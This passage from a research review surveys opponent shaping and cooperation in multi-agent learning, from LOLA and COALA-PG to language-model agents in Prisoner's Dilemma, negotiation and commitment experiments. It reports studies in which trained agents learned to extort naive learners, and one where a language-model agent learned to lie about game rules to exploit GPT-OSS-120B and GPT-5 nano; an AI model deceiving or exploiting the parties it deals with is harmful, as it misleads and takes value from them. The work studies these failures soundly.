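Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, presented at ICLR 2025, proposed that cooperation between shapers arises from mutual extortion. They tested the idea on the running game with 2 points added to every payoff, using policies with five probabilities of cooperating, exact gradients and 32 random seeds. They trained shapers against different co-players:

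1. Against naive learners, the shapers learned to extort, even when they started out by always defecting.
2. When two shapers trained in this way then played each other and continued to learn, their extortion policies turned into cooperative ones.
3. In a mixed group of naive learners and shapers, the shapers learned to cooperate with each other. In a group consisting only of shapers, they remained stuck in mutual defection.

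In the mixed group, each shaper's update combines two pressures. Games against naive learners push the shaper from defection towards extortion, while games against other shapers push it from extortion towards cooperation. In a group of shapers alone, nobody updates during a trial, so an agent never observes that its defection makes others less cooperative later, or that reciprocity makes them more so. The threshold calculated above also implies that shapers alone should fail to reach cooperation, because agents that begin near mutual defection do not reciprocate enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

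This also explains why M-FOS cooperated with copies of itself. Lu and colleagues first trained each M-FOS agent with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents.

Meulemans and colleagues tested their account further with LOLA. A LOLA agent imagines a naive learner that starts from the other agent's current policy. When the LOLA agent looks only a few updates ahead, the imagined learner still resembles the other agent, so both pressures apply. When it looks many updates ahead, the imagined learner's policy has moved far from the other agent's, and only the pressure to extort remains. As predicted, LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead but did badly when they looked many updates ahead. When the researchers froze a LOLA agent that looked 20 updates ahead and trained a new naive learner against it, the agent extorted the learner into cooperating,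 so the failure was not due to unconditional defection.

### Learning-aware policy gradients

The experiments with exact gradients required full knowledge of the policies. For more complex games, Meulemans and colleagues developed an algorithm called COALA-PG. Like SHAPER, it trains a single network that remembers the whole trial. The main difficulty is deciding which actions deserve credit for later rewards when the co-player learns from B games played in parallel. COALA-PG changes the shaper's parameters in the direction

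E[Σ_b Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t,b | h_t,b) · G_t]

where a_t,b is the shaper's action at step t of parallel game b, h_t,b is everything it has observed in that game since the trial began, and G_t is its total reward from step t to the end of the trial, averaged over all B games.

An ordinary learner credits an action only with later rewards in the same game. But an action in one game also affects the co-player's next update, which changes the co-player's behavior in every game. COALA-PG therefore credits the action with later rewards averaged over all the games. It then sums the B games' contributions to the policy gradient instead of averaging them, because a single action in a large batch has little influence on the co-player's update, and averaging would make the learning signal vanish.

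Meulemans and colleagues proved that this gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and argued that M-FOS's update gives the wrong relative weight to rewards from current and later episodes. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with neural networks and five random seeds, shapers trained with COALA-PG began a trial by encouraging naive learners to cooperate and exploited them towards the end. In groups that included both shapers and naive learners, the shapers cooperated with each other without being told which kind of co-player they faced. The same networks learned to defect when trained with M-FOS's update, or with a version that ignored the batch. COALA-PG also failed to produce cooperation when the naive learners were removed from the group.

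They then used a two-player version of Cleanup with three cells in a row, a river at one end and an orchard at the other. Players can move, do nothing, or zap each other, which freezes the target for a while. Shapers trained with the other methods harvested all the time and left the cleaning to naive learners. COALA-PG shapers did some of the cleaning themselves, though less than the naive learners. This produced more apples, and rewards were higher than with the other methods, by about 60 per cent for the shaper and 40 per cent for the naive learner.

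When they met each other, shapers from mixed groups cleaned at a rate of 38 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for shapers trained only against naive learners. They also zapped each other slightly less, at 5 per cent compared with 7. Cooperation here requires a sequence of actions, so these results are better evidence about sequential social dilemmas than results from matrix games, although the three-cell map is much simpler than the full game. The naive learners needed a head start because they learned too slowly from scratch.

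### Cooperation without designated naive learners

The approach still requires two kinds of agent, naive ones that update often and shapers that update slowly. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on COALA-PG, tried to combine both roles in every agent. Their agents use in-context learning, in which a network adapts to what it has observed in the current episode without changing its parameters. Such an agent adapts quickly within a game, as a naive learner does between games, so another agent can extort it. Across many games, its slow parameter updates can teach it to extort others.

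Their agents played the running game, again with 2 points added to every payoff, for 100 rounds per episode. Each learning agent played half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed program. The program remembered only the previous round, and its five probabilities of cooperating were drawn at random. The learning agents saw the whole episode so far but were never told which opponent they were playing.

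Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment. The other was a new method called predictive policy improvement, or PPI. A PPI agent has a network that predicts its own next action as well as its next observation and reward. To choose an action, it simulates 15 rounds ahead and then adjusts its predicted behaviour:

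π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) · exp(βQ(h, a))

Here h is the history of the episode, p is the network's prediction of the agent's own action, Q is the estimated return from action a, and β controls the strength of the adjustment. The researchers first pre-train the network on 200,000 games between random fixed programs. After applying the adjustment, they retrain the network on the resulting games so that it learns to predict the improved behaviour.

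With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten random seeds. They defected in two variations of the experiment:

- In one, the researchers told each agent which co-player it faced, including a fixed program's exact probabilities.
- In the other, they removed the fixed programs, so that learning agents trained only against each other. For PPI, they also replaced the pre-training games with random actions, so this variation changed two things at once.

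The two failures may have the same cause. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can use a separate policy for that case. It no longer has to work out how its co-player behaves, and its games against fixed programs don't change its behaviour towards other learners.

To check the proposed mechanism, Weis and colleagues reproduced it in stages:

1. They trained a PPI agent only against fixed programs. It learned to identify each program's behaviour and adopt the best reply within an episode.
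2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it and took the larger share of the reward.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion in this way and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within episodes and then across them.

The third stage, which is the crucial one, was less reliable with A2C. The A2C agents initially moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. The A2C extorter also earned more than the PPI extorter. In the running game's units, it averaged about −0.75, while the PPI extorter averaged about −1.1, slightly less than mutual cooperation would have given it. Weis and colleagues suggest that the A2C extorter had found a complex way to exploit its particular co-player, and that the PPI extorter's policy was more regular.

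Weis and colleagues argue that their method could scale to foundation models, which already learn in context and train on diverse data. This remains a conjecture, because their agents had small recurrent networks and played only one two-player matrix game. Whether diverse training data would have the same effect as the fixed programs is also untested. The programs covered the possible one-round strategies evenly, but the behaviour in a language model's training data may not.

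### Shaping language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model can shape another's learning. Their method, ShapeLLM, puts both kinds of memory into the shaper's prompt, which includes what both players did in the previous round and how often each of the four outcomes has occurred in the trial so far. The co-player's prompt describes only the game and the previous round.

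Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open-weight Google model with about two billion parameters. They chose each move by outputting a single token. The researchers trained them by adjusting a small number of added parameters with proximal policy optimisation. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The co-player updated after every episode and the shaper after every trial.

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Two naive learners ended up defecting against each other, with 1 point each per round. In the main experiment, the shaper averaged 3.96 points per round and its co-player 0.10, over five random seeds. Against three other versions of the co-player, which initially cooperated about 75, 50 and 25 per cent of the time, the shaper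 averaged 3.97.

These results exceed what a fixed extortion strategy can achieve. In this game, a co-player that looks for its best reply will cooperate only if the shaper reciprocates more than a third of the time, which limits a fixed extorter to about 3.67 points. The language-model co-player accepted far less than it could have secured by defecting. It had learned to cooperate while the shaper still cooperated fairly often, and the shaper then gradually cooperated less.

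The shaper's advantage came from training over whole trials, during which it could see the effects of its co-player's updates. Its extra information alone does not explain its success, because when Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner a summary of the current episode, the game still ended in mutual defection.

They also report a "cooperative" Prisoner's Dilemma, in which they raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, above the 4 points it would get for exploiting its co-player. The shaper averaged 5.88 points and its co-player 2.86. Two naive learners still defected in the modified game, so the result shows that an agent with changed preferences can use shaping to get a selfish learner to cooperate. It does not show that cooperation emerges in the ordinary game, where the same kind of shaper chose exploitation. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a similar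 result for M-FOS, which led its co-players to full cooperation when its objective was the average reward of both players.

Changing preferences did not always help the language models. When Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, the equilibrium shifted to one where the shaper cooperates and its co-player defects. In a Stag Hunt, where the players' interests align more closely, shaping worked without changing the payoffs. Two naive learners settled on the worse equilibrium in 90 per cent of runs and averaged 1.30 points each, whereas a shaper and a naive learner averaged 3.96 each, close to the maximum of 4.

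All the shapers in these experiments trained against naive learners, so the results correspond only to the first step in the account by Meulemans and colleagues. The experiments show that a language model can learn to exploit another that is still learning, but not whether two such shapers would go on to cooperate. They also excluded conversation, which would let language models make offers, threats and promises before they act.

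## Exploitation and commitment among language-model agents

Language models may start out more willing to cooperate than the small networks used in most earlier experiments, because they have learned from human writing about fairness and trust and their developers have trained them to be helpful. But helpfulness can also make an agent easy to exploit, and its partners can use language to deceive it.

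Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models in three two-player games of ten rounds each:

- A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models could not simply recall the game.
- Split No-Comm, a version of the negotiation game used earlier to test Advantage Alignment. The players know each other's values for the items but cannot exchange messages.
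- Trust-and-Split, a new game with messages. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other player values them at 1 point. Each sends one message, and then both claim coins at the same time, under the same sharing rule as in the negotiation game. They then see each other's hands and claims.

In Trust-and-Split, the players' combined score is highest when they state their hands honestly and the winner takes all the coins. The winner then gets 100 points, so each player averages 50 per round. A loser that also claims all the coins gets five of them, which adds 5 points to its score and takes 50 from the winner's. If both players always claim everything, each averages 27.5.

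Piche and colleagues first trained each agent on its own reward with GRPO, a standard algorithm for language models that compares each attempt with others at the same task. They used Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. Every model ended at the greedy payoff in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them began above that payoff and stopped cooperating during training. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents still reported their hands honestly, but then claimed all the coins.

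### Advantage Alignment at language-model scale

Advantage Alignment, which trains agents to reciprocate, needs estimates of both agents' advantages. These usually come from a separate network, which tends to be unreliable for language models. Piche and colleagues made two changes:

1. They play a group of complete games from the same random seed, so that the hands or item values are the same in all of them. An agent's advantage is its return minus the average return in the group's other games. The difference then reflects the agents' choices and not the luck of the draw.
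2. In half of the games, the agent plays against an earlier version of itself. Each version is a small set of added weights, so many of them can be stored cheaply.

Agents became greedy in Split No-Comm without earlier versions as opponents, and they hardly improved on the untrained model in Trust-and-Split without the shared seeds. All runs ended in greedy play without the shaping term, but the term can also be too strong. It multiplies the agent's own past advantage by its co-player's current one. The product is positive when both are negative, so agents can increase it by doing badly themselves.

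The table shows average points per round, with the first-named agent's payoff first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperator and the defector are fixed programs. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperator is a model trained on the sum of both agents' rewards, and the defector is a model trained on its own reward.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Defector with defector | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
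| Cooperator with defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

Defectors exploited the unconditional cooperators heavily but gained little from agents trained with Advantage Alignment. In Split No-Comm, a partner of such an agent gets 102.7 points by cooperating and 86.5 by defecting, so it has a reason to cooperate.

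The Trust-and-Split averages include two failed training runs, out of eight, that ended in greedy play. If those two agents behaved like the trained defectors, the other six averaged about 46 points when paired with themselves. When paired with cooperators, the six would have averaged about 43 points and their partners about 44. The failed runs may therefore account for all the apparent exploitation of cooperators in that game, though not in Split No-Comm.

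### Partners that learn to lie

A fixed defector is a mild test because it does not look for weaknesses in its opponent. Piche and colleagues also froze several agents and trained a new selfish agent against each. On average over eight runs, the new agent learned to cooperate when its opponent had been trained with Advantage Alignment.

Models without this training did worse. In Trust-and-Split, the newcomer began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, after about 50 training steps. Sometimes it lied about the rules. When it had scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and its partner should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and used its reasoning to do arithmetic rather than check whether they were true. In a single run, another newcomer learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from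 2025. Both exploited models were set to low reasoning effort, so the results may not hold when they reason for longer.

Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games. Training produced successful agents only from Qwen-2.5-7B. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model's output became malformed.

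### How cooperative are models to begin with?

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models in stories about high-stakes decisions. GPT-5.1 turned entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each with the structure of a two-player game. In one of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. The story describes the outcomes in words, not numbers. Each model plays both sides, and the two sides can't communicate.

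In the Prisoner's Dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47 per cent of the time on average, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Mutual cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma stories |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% |

When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91 per cent of the time.

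Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found the same pattern in abstract games. Their Prisoner's Dilemma adds 3 points to every payoff in the running game. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 defected nearly every time, although they had often cooperated in the stories. Only GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

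The same model may therefore cooperate or not depending on how a researcher presents the game. The two studies differ in instructions and setting, so comparing them cannot show which matters more. The stories also involve people outside the game, such as patients or the public, whom cooperation would protect. A model that cooperates in a story may be doing so to protect them more than to help the other player.

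### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Apart from GPT-4o, all date from 2025. Every combination of models played four games:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the lower seller gets $2 more than the lower price and the other gets $2 less. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to $2.
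- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the proceeds. Both get $10 if they cooperate and $4 if they defect.
- A public goods game for three players, in which the pool grows by half before the players share it.

Two of the mechanisms rely on memory. Under repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see what happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier co-players behaved towards others.

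Mediators and contracts rely on commitment, and the models had to design these themselves:

1. Every agent writes a proposal. A mediator proposal states which action the mediator will take for the agents that delegate, depending on how many do so. A contract proposal lists payments between the players for each action.
2. Each agent votes for all the proposals it approves of. The proposal with the most votes wins, and chance breaks ties.
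3. Each agent decides whether to delegate to the winning mediator or accept the winning contract.
4. The agents play the game, and the experimenters' program carries out the mediator's actions or the payments.

The table gives average payoffs over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the results of a 1,000-step simulation in which models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less, as would happen if users switched to the higher-earning models.

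| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller version of reputation, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that play is likely enough to continue in the mechanisms that depend on future rounds. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium under each of them, so the differences in the table depend largely on which strategies the models find and how well they judge each other's behaviour.

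Reputation worked poorly partly because a good record brought little reward. Agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. They did punish, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected. More information made the results worse, perhaps because the models handle long histories badly.

Contracts and mediators needed only one good proposal to succeed, because the agents could vote down the bad ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The share was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

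GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with mediators because it often failed to delegate. It sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because other players' payments added to its total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

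In a simulation where more successful models spread, cooperation fell without a mechanism but rose to nearly 100 per cent with repetition, mediators or contracts. With these mechanisms, the less cooperative models did not profit in the long run. This is encouraging evidence for commitment devices, but the simulation included only six existing models, none of which had been trained to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues leave specially trained agents and sequential social dilemmas to later work.

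### A promise in a prompt

Cobben and colleagues also studied commitment, but only described it to the models. To each story, they added a short passage describing a message, a commitment, a mediator, a penalty or a payment. They wrote each passage in conversational, formal, trust-based and moral styles, then tested all 20 versions on six models across all 1,535 scenarios.

Without commitments or mediators, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 62 per cent of cases. Commitments raised this by only 3 percentage points, and mediators by 31. Commitment may still be useful to language models, since the wording of the passages provides another explanation for the small gain.

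In the commitment passage, the other party has signed a binding contract to cooperate regardless of what the model does, and the model has promised nothing in return. An unconditional commitment like this gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the small gain is about what game theory would predict. It does not show how a conditional commitment would affect cooperation.

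In the mediator passage, a respected expert advises the model to cooperate. Advice does not make cooperation the better choice for a self-interested player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so the large gain must come from something else, such as a tendency to follow advice. The gain is also a poor sign of safety, because a dishonest adviser could exploit that tendency.

Nothing enforces these promises either. In Chicken, both players read that the other had committed to swerving, and many responded by going straight, which raised crashes from 6 to 38 per cent of cases. If the contracts had been enforced, both players would have had to swerve, and there would have been no crashes. Non-binding messages also raised crashes, to 26 per cent.

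An enforced promise removes an option or changes a payoff whether or not anyone believes it, while a promise that is only described works only through the reader's belief in it and reaction to its wording. The models in *CoopEval* also learn about mechanisms from a prompt, but a program carries out what they agreed to, so a model that misjudges the terms loses points. Their proposals and votes give evidence of whether models can set up a commitment as well as respond to one.

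### Agents that read each other's code

Programs can serve as commitments too, as in program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini (2025), to write such programs. Two agents take turns. On an agent's turn, o4-mini receives the other agent's code and writes a program in response. The system runs the program and returns any error messages and game results, which o4-mini uses to revise it.

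The method quickly found the best outcome in three coordination games. In one, the agents get 11 points each if they choose the right pair of actions, but lose 30 points each for some mismatches. The method was much less stable in a grid world where two agents have to lift food together. Performance swung widely between revisions and fell later, so the procedure returned the best pair of programs it had found.

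None of these tasks is a social dilemma, and since the agents want the same outcome, neither has a reason to deceive the other. o4-mini reads its partner's code only when writing its own program, so the finished programs don't read each other during play. In the running example, a one-shot game, the best reply to a program that cannot react is to defect. To cooperate, the agents would have to write programs that respond to their partner's code during play.

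Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied social dilemmas by having language models submit programs in two-player games and in simulated populations. They tracked how the programs changed over repeated games. Some programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive. Open code therefore does not prevent deception. A program could, for example, defect under a rare condition that its reader overlooks.

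*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could inspect each other's code, but analysing it proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. The paper replaces code with strategies written in prose, which a language model interprets. It argues that the model can recognise when two strategies make similar promises to cooperate conditionally, even if their wording differs. This would avoid the brittleness of comparing program texts, but the players would have to trust the model's interpretation.

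*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) provides machine-checked proofs of what happens when any two of eight simple programs meet. People wrote some of the proofs, and an agent built on Claude models wrote others. The proof checker verifies each step, so nobody has to trust the language model. However, programs written by deployed agents would be far more complicated than these eight.

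### Separating conditional cooperation from agreeableness

An agent that cooperates with a cooperative partner may be responding to that partner's commitment, or it may just be agreeable by habit. The two explanations predict different behaviour when the friendliness of the partner's language doesn't match its actual commitment. Suppose an agent is told to maximise its own points and plays the running game once. Its co-player sends either a warm or a curt message. The agent also knows whether an enforced device will bind the co-player to cooperate if the agent binds itself too, or will leave the co-player free.

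| Co-player's message | Is the co-player's promise binding? | Agreeable agent | Conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Yes | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Warm | No | Cooperates | Defects |
| Curt | Yes | Less likely to cooperate | Cooperates |
| Curt | No | Less likely to cooperate | Defects |

Researchers should test the agent against fixed programs and other models as well as copies of itself. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate, so a model that cooperates with its own copy might act differently with other co-players. Researchers should also vary the story and the names of the actions, since both can change a model's choice.

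A repeated version could then test whether a partner can learn to exploit the agent's cooperation. The researchers would freeze the agent and train a selfish newcomer against it, as Piche and colleagues did. In the running example, the newcomer would learn to get 0 per round against an unconditional cooperator, but could average no more than −1 in the long run against a tit-for-tat player. A newcomer that averages well above −1 against the agent has learned to exploit it.

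This version should leave out private information. GPT-OSS-120B lost points in Trust-and-Split by believing false claims, which could reflect gullibility about facts rather than a general willingness to let others take more. In the running game, each player sees everything the other has done, so gullibility about facts would not explain why an agent keeps cooperating with a defector.

Piche and colleagues trained exploiters and Tewolde and colleagues enforced commitments, but neither study combined the two. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and providers had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their runs. A combined test on newer models would show whether agents that agree to a mediator or contract also resist a partner trained to find gaps in the terms.

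## Opponent shaping with more than two players

In a two-player game, an agent can punish a defector by withdrawing its own cooperation. In a larger group, withdrawing cooperation also hurts the other cooperators, and each learner has less influence over what the shaper does next. Commitment also has problems in larger groups. With four players, no order of commitments leads to an efficient outcome in every game, and Zhu and colleagues' groups of ten seem to have agreed on plans that let some players contribute nothing.

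### How influence shrinks in a larger group

The running game extends to n players with the same payoffs. Each player gets 2 points for every co-player who cooperates, plus 1 point for defecting, and everyone then loses 3 points. With five players, everyone gets 5 points if all cooperate and −2 if all defect. The calculations below are illustrations and don't come from a published study. They use a discount factor γ of 0.96, as in the LOLA experiments.

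Getting learners to start cooperating is the hard part, but once everyone plays grim trigger, full cooperation is easier to sustain in a larger group. With n players, a defector gains 1 point once and then loses 2n − 3 points in every later round, so cooperation is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is at least 1/(2n − 2). This threshold falls from 1/2 with two players to 1/8 with five.

Suppose that one shaper faces n − 1 naive learners. It cooperates with a probability equal to the share of learners who cooperated in the previous round. A learner that cooperates gives up 1 point and raises this probability by 1/(n − 1). The shaper's cooperation is worth 2 points to the learner one round later, so the learner's expected return on its sacrifice is

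2γ/(n − 1) = 1.92/(n − 1)

With two players, the learner gets back 1.92 points, nearly twice what it gave up, but with three it gets back only 0.96 points, slightly less than it gave up.

The shaper could instead cooperate only if every learner cooperated. When all the other learners cooperate, each learner's choice determines what the shaper does, and cooperating returns 1.92 points in a group of any size. But when each of the others cooperates only half the time, the return is 1.92 · (1/2)^(n−2), because a single defection makes the shaper defect.

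| Players | Return under the proportional rule | Return under the strict rule, if the other learners cooperate half the time | How often the others must cooperate for the strict rule to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.92 | No other learners |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 80% |

The strict rule can therefore keep a cooperative group cooperating, but learners that start by choosing at random will struggle to learn to cooperate under it.

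Adding shapers raises the return on a learner's cooperation. If m shapers all follow the proportional rule, the return is 1.92m/(n − m) points, which exceeds 1 once shapers make up about 34 per cent of the group. If every player reciprocates in proportion to what all its co-players did, the return is 1.92 points for any n, because each player influences n − 1 others by 1/(n − 1) each. Experiments in which all agents learn by the same shaping method therefore avoid the lone shaper's problem.

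But cooperation in a group like this is fragile. If one of five players always defects, each of the other four sees at most three of its four co-players cooperate. The average cooperation rate among the four falls to 3/4, then to 9/16, and eventually to zero. A more forgiving rule would keep the four cooperating, but the defector would then gain by defecting.

### Shapers among naive learners

In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested shaping in groups of three, four and five players. They extended SHAPER, which uses a single recurrent network that retains its memory throughout a trial, and compared it with LOLA and with naive learners. Each trial had 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds, and all the naive learners updated at the same time.

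They used four repeated games and ran each setting with five random seeds:

| Game | What cooperation achieves | Why a player might defect |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each cooperator gives every co-player 2 points | Defecting earns 1 point more |
| Snowdrift | One player is enough to clear the road, and all who shovel share a fixed cost | Those who don't shovel can still use the road |
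| Tragedy of the Commons | If enough players pay 3 points, everyone gets 5 | Those who don't pay also get the 5 points |
| Stag Hunt | If a majority hunts, at a cost of 3 points each, the catch grows with the number of hunters | Everyone shares the catch equally |

This Prisoner's Dilemma has the same incentives as the extended running game. Unlike the two-player version, the Stag Hunt here also tempts players to free-ride. With five players, three hunters bring in a catch worth 3.6 points to each player, but each hunter's net gain is only 0.6.

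With one shaper in the group, SHAPER raised total welfare more than LOLA did in most games. It also exploited its co-players in every three-player game. Its success varied in larger groups, and the advantage of both shaping methods over naive learning shrank as the number of players grew. SHAPER had particular difficulty in the Stag Hunt and the Tragedy of the Commons, where a single shaper can't produce the benefit without getting several learners to cooperate at once.

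Souly and colleagues describe this comparison inconsistently. They write in the abstract that model-based methods such as LOLA achieve better welfare than naive learning, but in the introduction that model-free methods such as SHAPER do better than model-based ones in games with more players. Their results support the claim in the introduction.

The number of players is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In both the four-player and five-player versions of the Tragedy of the Commons, at least three players must cooperate to produce the benefit. If everyone chooses at random, this happens 31 per cent of the time with four players and 50 per cent of the time with five. Agents that explore at random are therefore more likely to discover the benefit in the larger group.

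SHAPER's success in the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma is consistent with the return of 0.96 calculated above. A shaper can learn a better rule than proportional reciprocity, and naive learners don't always find their best reply, as M-FOS's two-player results showed.

Total welfare can also be high when one player exploits the others. If four players in the five-player running game cooperate and one always defects, the defector gets 6 points and the others get 3 each, for a total of 18. The total would be 25 if everyone cooperated and −10 if everyone defected, so the group achieves 80 per cent of the possible gain. The exploited players are still much better off than under mutual defection, which may make this kind of exploitation easier to sustain than in a two-player game. Souly and colleagues report that SHAPER agents either scored about the same as their naive co-players or exploited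 them heavily, especially in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. When SHAPER agents could not exploit the others, they sometimes accepted lower rewards to avoid an outcome that was bad for everyone.

### Several shapers in one group

In Snowdrift, welfare rose with the number of shapers, because only one player has to shovel and the shapers became better at getting a naive learner to do it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When shapers were in the majority, they exploited the remaining naive learners so much that total welfare fell.

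This optimum is close to the 34 per cent threshold in the illustration, but the match may be a coincidence. The SHAPER agents were free to learn other rules, and in groups of three to five, "about a third" can only mean one or two players.

In the Stag Hunt and the Tragedy of the Commons, two shapers coordinated in a group of three. One cooperated along with the naive learner while the other defected and shared the benefit. Shapers failed to coordinate in larger groups or when all three players were shapers. Coordination would help most in these games, so the failures are a serious limitation.

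Souly and colleagues trained shapers by evolution, in fixed groups whose members played only with each other, and built each new generation from the most successful groups. A shaper that gave up some reward to help another member could survive if its group did well, so the results with several shapers don't show what would happen if every shaper had a different owner and learned only from its own reward.

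### Advantage Alignment in a group of seven

The many-player results for Advantage Alignment are more encouraging. Duque and colleagues extended their formula by adding up the advantages of all the co-players:

A*ⁱ_t = Aⁱ_t + βγ · (Σ γ^(t−k) Aⁱ_k) · Σ Aʲ_t

The first sum runs over earlier steps k and still measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent. The second sum runs over the co-players j.

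The formula does not distinguish between co-players. Suppose one of two co-players has just cooperated and the other has defected. The first sum combines the effects of both actions into a single number, and the second counts a benefit to the defector the same as a benefit to the cooperator, so the agent either rewards both or punishes both.

Duque and colleagues tested the method in Commons Harvest, Melting Pot's version of Harvest. Seven agents shared six apple patches, and each saw only its surroundings, as raw pixels. During training, five agents used the current policy and two used earlier versions. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent shared the map with two exploiters that harvested greedily.

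The score is the average return of the five copies, scaled so that random play gets 0 and a selfish agent trained for a billion steps gets 1. Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 over two scenarios. Ordinary proximal policy optimisation scored 0.94, and the same algorithm trained on the sum of everyone's rewards scored 0.39. None of the other methods scored above 0.94.

These figures come from the best of ten training runs, a selection that follows the protocol of a Melting Pot contest. They show what the method can achieve but not how reliably it does so.

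The agents' behaviour also depended on β, the weight of the shaping term:

| β | Behaviour of the best agents |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | They ate apples as fast as possible |
| 1 | Each guarded a patch, zapped agents that came near, and harvested with moderate restraint |
| 2 | They moved along fixed routes and left some apples on every patch |

The score of 1.63 came from the agents that guarded their patches, while those with β = 2 did best on a measure of prosocial return. Guarding a patch removes the dilemma in a different way from reciprocity. An agent that controls its own patch is the one harmed by overharvesting it, so it has a selfish reason to leave some apples. This works where agents can exclude one another, but not for a shared atmosphere or in the running game, where defectors benefit from the others' cooperation anyway. As in the two-player matches, no agent learns during the evaluation,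 so it doesn't test shaping directly.

### Climate investment with companies and investors

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to InvestESG, a simulation of an economy over 100 years. In its standard version, five companies decide what share of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and three investors decide which companies to fund. Climate disasters destroy capital, and each company's spending lowers the risk for everyone.

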